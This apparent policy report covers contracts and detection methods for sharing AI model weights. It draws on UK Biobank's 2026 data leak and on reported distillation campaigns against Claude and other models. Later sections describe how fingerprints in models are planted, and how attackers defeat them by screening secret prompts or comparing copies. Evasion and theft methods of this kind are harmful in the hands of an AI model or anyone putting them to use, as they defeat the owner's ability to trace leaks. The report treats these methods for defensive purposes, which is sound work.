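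Anthropic's real power was its ability to refuse a new agreement, but refusing was expensive. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller developer might not survive those losses, so it would probably accept "all lawful uses", whatever it thought of the risks.

Developers can build limits into the system instead of writing a ban into the contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked memo, Amodei, who was criticising a competitor, called this "safety theater". A technical limit still raises a version of the department's objection, because the supplier decides when the system refuses.

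A developer negotiating with a government can address some of these problems before it delivers the weights. The department itself should sign the use limits, which should name specific prohibited acts, such as letting a weapon select and fire at a person without a human decision. Exceptions need a procedure that doesn't involve the developer during an operation. One workable term would be: "A named senior officer may authorise an exception in writing and must report it within 30 days to an independent reviewer with the necessary clearance." The reviewer could also tell the developer once a year whether the department has kept to the limits, without revealing any operation.

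In return, the developer could promise that each delivered version will keep working unchanged for a fixed term, with no expiring keys, and that it will support the model for 180 days if renewal talks fail. The developer would then give up its strongest technical means of enforcing the contract. A contract also probably can't stop a government from using its statutory powers against a supplier, so a developer that would never accept a particular use has to decide before delivery whether it can rely on the buyer's word.

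## Learning from biobank and clinical data agreements

Organisations that hold medical data have for decades relied on recipients to keep their promises. Health records, like model weights, are easy to copy and hard to track once shared. Thousands of institutions have signed data agreements, and some have broken them. The most useful case for drafters is UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers.

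### The usual clauses

Institutions sign UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) to receive its data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has its own terms for genomic data that researchers must apply to use. US health privacy law requires a data use agreement before a hospital or insurer shares a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and postcodes.

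| | UK Biobank (2022 version) | NIH, controlled genomic data | US limited data set, legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project** | One approved project | One approved research use, renewed each year | The agreement must state the permitted uses |
| **People** | Researchers at the institution; collaborating institutions sign separately | The lead researcher and listed colleagues; other institutions apply separately | The agreement must state who may use the data |
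| **Signature** | Someone with authority to bind the institution | The lead researcher and an institutional official | The law names no particular signatory |
| **Identifying people** | Forbidden, including attempts | Forbidden | Forbidden, and so is contacting them |
| **Passing data on** | Forbidden, except to data processors under a written contract | Forbidden outside the approved group | Only as the agreement permits; agents must accept the same limits |
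| **Checks** | Annual report; audit after a suspected serious incident | Annual report; security incidents reported within 24 hours | The recipient must report misuse; no audit right required |
| **Ending** | Destroy the data and confirm it in writing | Destroy the data, with narrow exceptions | No duty to delete required |

An agreement that met only the legal minimum in the last column would give the hospital no right to inspect the recipient's computers or to have the data deleted.

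Clinical trial data platforms require similar promises but keep control of the data. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project reviews proposals to reuse patient records from trials by Johnson & Johnson and other companies. Approved researchers sign a data use agreement and generally analyse the records on a secure platform. They can't download individual patients' data from it, so compliance with the ban on sharing depends less on their honesty.

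### Details of UK Biobank's agreement

Several of UK Biobank's terms would suit a licence for weights. Under its guidance for applicants, someone other than the lead researcher should sign the contract, which UK Biobank sends directly to the signatory. The lead researcher also signs, but only to confirm having read and understood the terms. Because the lead researcher isn't a party to the contract, UK Biobank would have to bring a contract claim against the institution. A personal undertaking from each researcher, as suggested earlier for the twelve, would give the owner of the weights a second claim, against the researcher.

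The institution must report on the project every year. If the report is late, the institution's rights are suspended until it arrives, and after three months UK Biobank may end the agreement. This rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove harm.

UK Biobank's publication clause is a good model for a developer that wants some warning of a paper but has no good reason to control it. Researchers send UK Biobank a copy two weeks before publication and normally don't need its approval. If the findings are likely to cause controversy, the researchers must say so in advance, and UK Biobank can comment publicly but can't stop the paper.

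The liability terms are less clear. Each side's liability is generally limited to the fees for access, but the limit doesn't apply if the institution passes on data, tries to identify a volunteer or causes a security incident. Another clause says that neither side is liable for lost reputation or indirect loss. The exceptions to the limit probably override that clause, since they begin "Nothing in this MTA shall operate to exclude or limit" the institution's liability. But much of the damage from a leak is to the owner's reputation, so the parties could dispute whether it is covered. A licence for weights should state which clause prevails.

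The agreement also excludes claims by anyone who isn't a party to it. If a hospital sells volunteers' records, the volunteers can't sue the hospital under this contract, although data protection law may give them other claims.

### A breach of the NIH terms

Bryan Pesta, a tenured business professor at Cleveland State University, obtained genetic data through NIH and used it in a 2019 paper on ancestry and intelligence. After other academics complained, NIH concluded that he had gone beyond the research it had approved and had broken its data-handling rules. It barred him from its controlled data for three years. The university dismissed him in 2022, and he sued, arguing that the university had punished him for his research.

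NIH's ban and the loss of a tenured job are severe sanctions, and neither required NIH to win a lawsuit for damages. Enforcement was possible here because Pesta published, so anyone could compare his paper with the purpose stated in his application. A recipient who uses model weights for a forbidden purpose may never publish anything, so a developer can't count on outsiders to notice the misuse.

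His case also shows why the approved purpose needs careful wording. The owner can't enforce a purpose that covers almost any study, but an institution might use a narrow one as a pretext to punish unpopular work. A licence can reduce that danger by letting researchers ask for a change of purpose and requiring the owner to explain any refusal in writing.

### Three listings on Xianyu

In June, UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's account of a much larger breach. On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed the charity to report that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 related listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summaries that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, including one that described data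 on all 500,000.

UK Biobank traced the listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals and asked the lead researchers to explain:

- **Second Xiangya Hospital.** A postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported data and offered it for sale.
- **Tongji Hospital.** A temporary employee, also unregistered, had got in through a registered researcher's account and done the same.
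- **Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital**, working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. A screenshot in the listing came from their project, but nobody could explain how the seller got it.

UK Biobank banned all four hospitals. Alibaba removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone, stopped calculations that were still running and emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them.

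UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data. The independent expert on the review wrote that none of UK Biobank's controls had detected the listings, and that it might never have known about them without the tip. Even a search that found all of the roughly 160 listings would have been hard to use, because only three appeared to offer volunteers' records.

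The charity believes that nobody bought the data, and it may be right, but the sellers did supply some. A company working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from the Tongji seller, and the lead researcher at Beijing Chao-Yang obtained a dataset during their own enquiries. The committee acknowledges that it relied heavily on the institutions' accounts and had little chance to check them. A contract should therefore require a recipient to preserve login records and devices after a suspected breach, so that the owner can check the recipient's written account against them.

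### Tracing the data to a project

Under UK Biobank's agreement, the research data identifies each volunteer by a coded number instead of a name, and that number is different in each project. UK Biobank staff could compare the numbers in a screenshot with their own records to find which project had received them.

This worked well at Second Xiangya and Tongji, but the Beijing listing was more confusing. Its screenshot matched the Beijing project, while the dataset the seller supplied matched a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, which had several collaborators. By June UK Biobank had written to the Shanghai institutions but still couldn't explain the mismatch. It had banned the two hospitals linked to the screenshot and said it might revisit the ban after the investigation.

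A matching number identifies the project that received the data, but not who took it. A fingerprint in a copy of the weights would have the same limit. An agreement could therefore let the owner suspend the matching recipient at once, but make a permanent ban depend on the findings of an investigation.

UK Biobank's agreement allows it to exclude every researcher at an institution indefinitely after a serious breach, and to inform the institution's funders and regulators. This gives institutions a strong reason to police their staff, but a ban also punishes colleagues on unrelated projects who couldn't have known about the breach. A university signing an agreement for access to model weights should ask that any ban cover only the department at fault, unless the university knew of the problem or failed to cooperate.

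### A possible crime

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has asked about a possible criminal offence by someone other than UK Biobank. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. The offence, which is punishable by a fine, also covers offering such data for sale.

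A prosecution would face at least two obstacles. The suspects appear to be in China, and a court might have to decide whether coded records are still personal data when the seller can't link them to names. UK Biobank's agreement requires researchers to treat the records as if they were personal data, but a contract can't determine the scope of a criminal offence.

The offence would not normally apply to someone who sold stolen weights, but it could if the model had memorised people's records, which is a real possibility for a model trained on medical data. Other offences, such as theft of trade secrets in the United States, might cover an ordinary leak.

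### 700 missing confirmations

Until 2024, approved institutions could download UK Biobank's data to their own computers and had to delete it when the project ended. UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 had not confirmed deletion, although their agreements had expired and UK Biobank had sent reminders. If those 700 are all among the 1,500, as seems likely, almost half of the institutions with downloads were in default.

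Some of the 700 institutions probably deleted the data without sending the email, perhaps because the researcher had moved on, but UK Biobank can't tell them apart from institutions that still have a copy. Old copies have also leaked by accident. Researchers often publish their code on sites such as GitHub, as journals require, and sometimes upload volunteers' records along with it.

The committee wants UK Biobank to check deletions through risk-based audits, and says the agreement allows them. The 2022 wording may not allow them in every case. It lets UK Biobank audit when it "reasonably believes" that a security incident or other serious incident has occurred, and an institution that has only failed to return a form could argue that nothing serious has happened. A licence for weights should therefore allow an inspection after the end date even if no incident is suspected.

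Even a few inspections can find recipients who kept the weights. Suppose a developer has 20 former recipients and five of them still have the weights on a machine they declared. If the developer inspects four recipients at random, it has about a 72% chance of finding at least one of the five. Inspections would probably miss a copy that someone had hidden on a home computer.

UK Biobank's deletion requirements have another gap. Institutions must destroy the data it supplied, but they may keep "Other Data", which is data they generated themselves, excluding findings and the material behind them. A table of volunteers' records with a few recalculated columns could be classed as either supplied data or Other Data. The same dispute could arise over a fine-tuned model, so the draft licence for the twelve researchers lists altered versions separately.

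### A deletion certificate

The draft licence already requires an authorised officer of each university to confirm deletion in writing. A bare statement that "all copies have been deleted" is too easy to sign without checking. A better certificate would make the officer find out what happened to each copy:

> I am authorised to sign for the university. The attached list names every machine and storage account that held the weights or an altered version. [Name] deleted all of these copies on [date], and the logs are attached. The last backup containing a copy expired on [date]. Each person named in Schedule A has confirmed in writing that they have no other copy. I have asked the computing department, and it knows of no copy elsewhere.

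This creates a record that would make a false statement easier to expose, and the questions may remind someone of a forgotten disk. It still can't prove that no copy exists.

The owner also needs a way to get institutions to respond. A university that has finished its project and published its paper has little reason to reply to an email about deletion. In *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a message to researchers about reopening the platform, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, wrote that only institutions that had met their obligations, including deletion for finished projects, would regain access. A developer could similarly refuse a university any new model until it sends the deletion certificate for the old one. This works as long as someone at the university wants the new model.

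### How the data left the platform

UK Biobank opened its online research platform to all approved researchers in 2021, partly because whole genomes were too large to download. In 2024 it made the platform the normal way to use all its data. About 3,000 projects kept the copies they already had until their agreements ended, and about 200 institutions received exemptions from the new rule.

The platform marked the files UK Biobank supplied so that nobody could download them. But researchers needed to download their results, and the platform couldn't distinguish a file of results from a file of volunteers' records. Someone could open the supplied records, change them slightly, save them as a new file and download it. UK Biobank believes this happened in all three cases. UK Biobank instructed researchers in training not to do this, and the company that runs the platform looked for suspicious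 downloads, but only after they had happened.

An output check would have inspected each file before it left the platform. The charity already knew it needed one. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and the health service that family doctors' records would not go on the platform without such a check. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as operating "seemingly without output checking".

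UK Biobank waited because of the cost. It estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it was planning an automated system instead. One part of that system receives the files that researchers want to take out, and the other uses AI to decide which are safe and which a person should look at. According to UK Biobank's invitation to suppliers, secure research environments had until then relied on manual checks, so there was little experience to build on.

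The estimate looks much more manageable for a developer that shares model weights with a dozen outside researchers. If 80 staff could serve all 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed, each would serve about 357. At that rate, checking files for twelve researchers would take about an hour and a quarter a week. Files from inside a model may be harder to judge than tables of medical statistics, but even if each took ten times as long, one part-time employee could check them all, so UK Biobank's staffing objection wouldn't apply.

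The committee was too optimistic when it wrote that a breach like this one "should no longer be possible" once the checks are in place. A researcher can photograph a screen, and a careful thief can disguise records as something else. The checks would at least keep most leaks small, because nobody will photograph half a million rows. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, one expert called the end of downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement had a weakness "built on trust".

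### The platform since June

UK Biobank accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations, which include a dedicated security team, an outside review of its systems and a review of how it approves researchers. In April, UK Biobank told researchers to expect the platform to reopen in early May. It later aimed for September, but on 14 September researchers were still asking when they could log in.

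Under the plan Collins set out, researchers can't download anything at first. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand, and the automated system should follow in early 2027. The committee's more detailed timetable puts the AI part between April and June. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the platform will also restrict uploads from untrusted sources.

Caixin's news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) covers Collins's announcement on 22 October that an independent security company had found the platform met its requirements. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health records. A notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), on 16 December, advertises an update on a staged reopening. UK Biobank has paused applications for new projects and hopes to resume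 them in late 2026.

Much of the burden has fallen on researchers who had done nothing wrong. Some told UK Biobank that they would miss thesis deadlines or grant milestones. The charity covered their storage costs and extended every project by six months, but by 22 October the platform had already been closed for that long. Only 158 of the approximately 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed by 22 May that they were withdrawing.

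Closing the platform is hard to fault, since any other user could have taken data by the same route. But people who depend on a shared environment could lose access for months because of someone else's breach. A six-month closure would take up a third of an 18-month project like that of the twelve researchers, so they need a right to an extension as long as the closure.

### Why weights are different

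UK Biobank can lower the risk of a leak by changing the data. It gives a volunteer's location to the nearest square kilometre, or to a 10-kilometre square where few people live. It removes rare occupations and blurs the faces in brain scans. It can also split the data, for example by supplying precise locations in a separate project whose coded participant numbers don't match those in the main project. Many studies lose little from these changes because they are about groups of people.

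A developer can't protect weights in the same way. Rounding the weights makes the file smaller but usually leaves the model working, so a thief would still have something valuable. Rounding them enough to ruin the model for a thief would also ruin it for researchers. Splitting the file doesn't help much either, because a model's layers only work together.

A daily limit on how much data can leave protects model weights much better than health records, because 1% of a model's weights is close to worthless on its own, while a thief who takes 1% of UK Biobank's records has data on 5,000 people. Such a limit would have done little at UK Biobank, where a table small enough to pass as results could hold thousands of people's diagnoses.

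Biobank agreements and model-weight agreements also protect different people. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to take part, can withdraw, and can complain to a regulator. When their data leaked, the charity wrote to them individually. Confidentiality for weights mainly protects the developer's investment, though the public also benefits when it keeps a dangerous model away from criminals. These interests can conflict, since a developer might overlook a breach by an important customer or cite security to end a critic's access. It would help to put the terms that protect the public in a separate schedule that the developer can't waive without telling an independent reviewer.

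A person's genome stays the same for life and reveals something about their relatives, so UK Biobank can never assume an old copy is harmless. Most model weights, however, lose much of their commercial value when better models appear. A developer could agree to review the confidentiality of an old model after, say, three years, and release the universities from their duty of confidentiality if comparable models are public by then. It should not promise this for a model that could give serious help with a weapon, since age alone doesn't make that help safe.

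### When the weights contain the data

Weights can't be clearly separated from data when a model is trained on medical records. The Oversight Committee warned that such a model might reproduce the records if prompted. For similar reasons, NIH restricted the sharing of generative AI models trained on its controlled genomic data in 2025. A biobank's output checks therefore have to cover trained models as well as tables, and a quick look at a file of weights won't reveal what the model has memorised.

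Suppose the twelve researchers want to fine-tune the developer's secret model on UK Biobank data to see how it stores medical facts. Even if UK Biobank approved the project and the researchers found a way to bring the model and the data together, their obligations would conflict. The developer's licence requires them to keep every altered version of the model confidential. UK Biobank's agreement requires them to hand over the data and methods behind their published findings, or make them available to other researchers, and gives UK Biobank a permanent right to distribute that material, which could well include the altered model.

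The researchers must also confirm, to the best of their knowledge, that UK Biobank's use of the material won't infringe anyone else's rights. They would struggle to do that for a model they had promised to keep secret. UK Biobank doesn't negotiate its terms, so the developer would have to let UK Biobank distribute a version of the model's weights. An open model is therefore the sensible choice for this study.

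### Additional terms for the twelve researchers

If the researchers work in the developer's secure environment, the agreement should deal with borrowed logins, output checks and closures caused by someone else. UK Biobank's wording makes an institution responsible for researchers who work on the project, which may not cover someone who borrows a login. The postgraduate at Second Xiangya wasn't registered, so a hospital could dispute whether they counted as one of those researchers. The following terms avoid that dispute.

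1. **Logins.** "Only the people named in Schedule A may use the environment, and nobody may lend a login. Each university is responsible for anything done through its researchers' accounts, up to the limit in Schedule D. It is not responsible for acts that take place after it has reported an account as stolen."
2. **Output checks.** "The developer's staff will check each file before it leaves. They may refuse a file only if it contains weights, an altered version, or information from which someone could rebuild either. They must decide within two working days and give reasons for a refusal. They may not pass the researchers' findings to anyone else at the developer."
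3. **Closure.** "If the developer closes the environment because of another user's breach, it will keep the researchers' files and the same version of the model. It will extend the project by the length of the closure and pay any storage costs."

Like the earlier limit on who may read the researchers' prompts, the rule against passing on findings keeps the developer from seeing awkward results early. The universities could go further and ask for an outside checker paid by both sides.

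## Detecting a breach

A developer can enforce a term only after it learns that someone has broken it, and its chances of finding out depend on where the model runs. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can log every request. In a secure research environment, it can also record each file that leaves. When a recipient holds the weights, the developer has to search for public copies, inspect the recipient's machines or wait for someone to report a breach.

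### Accounts that behave alike

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed published account of detection through an interface. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it said breached its terms of service and its regional restrictions (it does not sell access to Claude in China).

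That is only about 670 exchanges per account, so a simple limit on each account might not have caught them. Such a limit might also have missed a later campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. In a letter to US lawmakers, reported by Lawfare, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. If all the accounts were equally active throughout that period, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, and a busy programmer could easily send more.

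Anthropic looks for accounts that behave alike. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. A request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

After linking the accounts to one another, a provider still has to work out who controls them. Anthropic says that request metadata (technical details that accompany a prompt) led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

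In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
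| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies by their totals. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was about half as large.

Attribution can go wrong when several companies use the same resellers. Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi for this reason, so anyone who assigned all the traffic in a pool of accounts to one company would have blamed Alibaba for its competitors' requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Real customers wrote those prompts, so their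 content would have looked like ordinary use.

The sixth company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such a buyer needs no account, and the developer can use its logs to trace the transcripts only to the reseller. An access agreement should therefore make transcripts confidential and forbid the recipient to sell or share them. MiniMax, the seventh, allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company.

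### Other reports, and the replies

Anthropic notes that OpenAI has raised the problem of distillation since early 2025 and that Google published its own account of such campaigns in 2026. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory names six companies, including StepFun, which is not among the seven in Anthropic's account. It lists versions of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude among the models they copied.

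The advisory supports the general claim, but the agencies were careless about details that would matter in court. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a court would need that clarified. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have used that model without breaking any interface terms.

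The accused companies have said little about the accounts. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba had not answered Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't reply to an inquiry sent outside office hours.

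Moonshot AI has denied a different claim, that it distilled its Kimi K3 model from existing ones. Responding to this speculation on 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, told reporters that K3's performance came from original architecture. The same month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Two weeks is hardly enough time to build all of K3 from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could have added some of them in the last stage of training, which can take days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers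 saw a lack of evidence for the accusation.

In a July statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's commerce ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to 财新网's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

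These replies combine two questions that a contract should separate: whether a customer collected answers for training, and how much those answers contributed to a finished model. Collecting them breaks a ban on distillation whether or not the customer's next model improves. The developer's logs can be good evidence of the collecting, but they are weak evidence of the contribution, which depends on training records that only the customer has. Outsiders can't check even the first question here, because Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, has published its conclusions but not the records behind them. An agreement should require a developer that alleges a breach to show the underlying logs to an independent reviewer.

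### Honest research that looks like theft

The three agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription. Academic experiments can look like this too. If the twelve researchers in the running example ask the model 2,000 factual questions, each in 50 wordings, they will send 100,000 repetitive prompts from a few related accounts, perhaps in the first week. Their one-page description of each study should therefore include the expected number of requests, the dates and the accounts.

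The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This would ruin a study if the developer wrongly suspected the researchers, who would then publish results based on answers the model doesn't normally give. The agreement should let the developer block or pause the named accounts but forbid it from secretly changing the answers they receive.

Hidden monitoring can also reduce trust in the developer. In July 2026 Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had been tracking whether users were in China (Hale, 2026, *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*). The agreement should list the kinds of data the developer collects, though it needn't reveal what triggers an alarm.

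### Records in a secure research environment

A limit on outgoing data slows a thief and can also reveal one, provided it applies to the whole project. If the 100 MB daily limit for the 400 GB model applied to each of the twelve researchers separately, someone with all twelve logins could take 1.2 GB a day and have the full file in 333 days, well within the 18-month term. With one limit for the whole project, the same person could take at most about 55 GB in that time, or 14% of the file.

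The developer should also look at totals over weeks. A chart might take up 200 KB, so a researcher who exports 99 MB every day is taking out the equivalent of nearly 500 charts a day without crossing the limit. There may be a good explanation, such as a large table of measurements, but the developer should ask for it.

An access record shows which login exported a file, but not who used it. At UK Biobank, unregistered people had used colleagues' logins. Requiring a physical security key for each person makes logins harder to share, though not impossible. For each export, the environment should store the time, login, device and a copy of the file. Without the copy, the two sides could later argue about whether a 90 MB file held charts or weights.

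### Searching for a copy in public

The easiest way to detect a leak outside the developer's systems is to look for exact copies of the weight file. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and two different files almost never produce the same one. If the developer gives each recipient a slightly different file, the hash of a leaked file shows whose copy it was. But changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so this test works only if the file is uploaded unchanged.

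McDuff and colleagues say that Hugging Face's programming interface and GitHub's search have made it much easier to track which licences people use. They also want tools to track whether people obey the licences, which is harder because a model's page doesn't show what its users do. Their licence generator puts a unique identifier in every licence. A developer could put a different identifier in each recipient's licence and search hosting sites for them, but a thief would probably delete the licence file before uploading the weights.

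### How a fingerprint works

A fingerprint is a hidden mark that the developer can test for after someone has renamed or altered the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues describe a method that uses secret prompts and unusual answers:

1. The developer has the model write a large number of ordinary-looking prompts, for example "The best place to read in the old town is the".
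2. For each prompt, it sets aside the most likely next words, which might be "library", "park" and "café". It then picks at random from the few words just below them, such as "harbour". The answer makes sense, but an unmarked model would seldom give it.
3. It trains the model to give the chosen answers, and mixes in ordinary text and some of the original weights to limit side effects.
4. To test a suspect model, it sends some of the secret prompts and counts how often the chosen answers come back.

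Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of these pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful. The pairs persisted after fine-tuning on standard instruction data. The developer needs many pairs because using one as evidence reveals its prompt, and a thief can then train the model to answer that prompt differently.

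Merging a marked model with others can dilute the mark. *MergePrint* (Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) trains the mark against a simulated merged model so that it remains detectable after a real merge. Another method, *FPEdit* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), marks a model by changing a small number of weights directly. It kept 95% to 100% of its marks after fine-tuning, and the marks also survived compression by rounding the weights or deleting some of them. A developer can't assume that one mark will survive all these changes in a model with 400 billion weights, so before delivery it should fine-tune, merge and compress a marked test copy and record how much of the mark remains.

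Those tests don't cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes attacks designed for ten recent schemes, which defeated all ten while keeping the models useful. Anyone who hosts a stolen model controls what it returns, so they can screen out suspicious prompts or alter the answers. Two recipients could also compare their copies to look for differences. Putting each secret pair in the copies of several randomly chosen recipients helps, because the two copies will share some pairs, but the number of pairs needed rises steeply with the number of people who cooperate.

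A fingerprint can therefore trace a careless leak much more reliably than a determined theft. It also affects research, because the twelve researchers study how the model represents facts and some of its answers would now be artificial. The developer should tell them that a fingerprint exists and confirm that it doesn't involve the subjects they study. Ordinary fine-tuning may weaken the fingerprint, so the agreement should forbid only deliberate removal.

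### How many innocent models would match

Suppose a developer has given copies of its model to 50 recipients and wants to test 2 million public models. Each copy carries a 32-bit fingerprint, made up of 32 secret prompts that each have two possible answers, counted as 0 and 1. Assume an unrelated model is equally likely to give either answer.

Comparing 50 fingerprints with 2 million models takes 100 million comparisons. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible fingerprints, so a developer that requires an exact match can expect about 0.02 false matches (100 million divided by 4.3 billion) and will probably not accuse anyone by mistake.

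But fine-tuning may have changed a few answers in a genuine leaked copy, so the developer might accept up to four wrong bits. The number of patterns that differ from a given fingerprint in at most four places is

1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449.

Each comparison is now 41,449 times as likely to match by chance, so the expected number of false matches rises to about 965. Testing only the 2,000 models of the right size and design would reduce that number to about one, which is still too many to support an accusation.

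A longer fingerprint solves the problem. With 128 bits, the developer can accept 16 wrong bits, the same proportion as before, and expect only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ false matches across the 2 million models. The contract should fix the fingerprint's length and the permitted number of errors before delivery. Otherwise the developer could loosen the rule until a model it already suspected counted as a match.

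The calculation treats public models as unrelated, but thousands of them may descend from the same popular model and share its answers. If that model matches by chance, many of its descendants will match too. A developer that finds a match should check the suspect model's known ancestors before blaming a recipient.

### Testing whether one model came from another

A derivation test checks whether one model was made from another. It needs no hidden mark, but the tester must have both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain after fine-tuning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to calculate how likely the similarity between two models would be if they had started from separate random numbers. The test correctly identified the related pairs among 210 pairs of public models. A second version can recognise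 individual parts copied from another model, even after someone has rearranged them to hide their origin.

A result like this is more convincing than a similarity score alone. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and suggested that Huawei had copied the Qwen model. Huawei denied this. To judge such a score, a court would need to know how often models with no common origin score as high.

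The test won't detect distillation, because a company that trains its own model on another model's answers starts from its own random weights. It also can't identify which recipient leaked a copy, since all the copies have the same origin. If a suspect model is available only through an interface, the developer can't run the test unless a court orders the owner to hand over the weights. A contract can avoid this problem for the recipient's own models by requiring the recipient to give any disputed model to a neutral expert.

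### Audits and people who speak up

An audit can find breaches that never become public, such as a copy on an unapproved server. It works best when the auditor can compare records that different people keep. Suppose a university's project log shows 2,000 hours of approved work on the machine that holds the weights, while the computing department's records show 3,100 hours of use. The university would have to explain the other 1,100 hours. They may have gone to maintenance or another project, but falsifying the project log alone would not have hidden them.

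A clause that lets the developer inspect without already suspecting a breach could read:

> Once a year, and at any time after a suspected breach, an independent auditor may inspect the machines in Schedule B and their records of logins, copies and jobs. The university must keep these records for two years after the licence ends. The auditor may report breaches to the developer but may not disclose research results. The developer pays for the audit unless the auditor finds a serious breach.

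An outsider needs to do the audit because the developer's own staff might otherwise learn about unpublished findings or a competitor's project. Many computing departments delete old logs automatically, so the contract needs to specify how long records are kept.

People can notice signs of a breach that don't show up in logs or audits. UK Biobank learned of the listings on Xianyu from an anonymous email, so a developer should publish an address that anyone can write to. The agreement should let the university's staff and students use it without asking a supervisor first, and should forbid retaliation against anyone who reports a concern in good faith. A tip can be mistaken or malicious, so it should prompt an inspection before anyone is accused.

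### Turning a finding into evidence

The recipient can dispute a fingerprint match because the developer made the marked copy and may still have it, so one of the developer's own employees could have leaked it. The developer should delete its marked copy after delivery, or log everyone who opens it. Before delivery, it should also give an independent person a sealed list of the fingerprints, so that nobody can claim the developer chose one afterwards to fit the leaked model.

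The other methods depend on records too, and the contract has to require them from the first day.

| Method | Records to keep | Term to include |
|---|---|---|
| Interface logs | Requests, times, accounts and the grounds for linking them | An independent reviewer may see the logs behind an accusation |
| Secure environment | Each exported file, with its login and device | Nobody may edit the records, and researchers may see their own |
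| Fingerprint | The sealed list, the results on test copies and the delivery log | A fixed matching rule, and a repeat of the test by a neutral expert |
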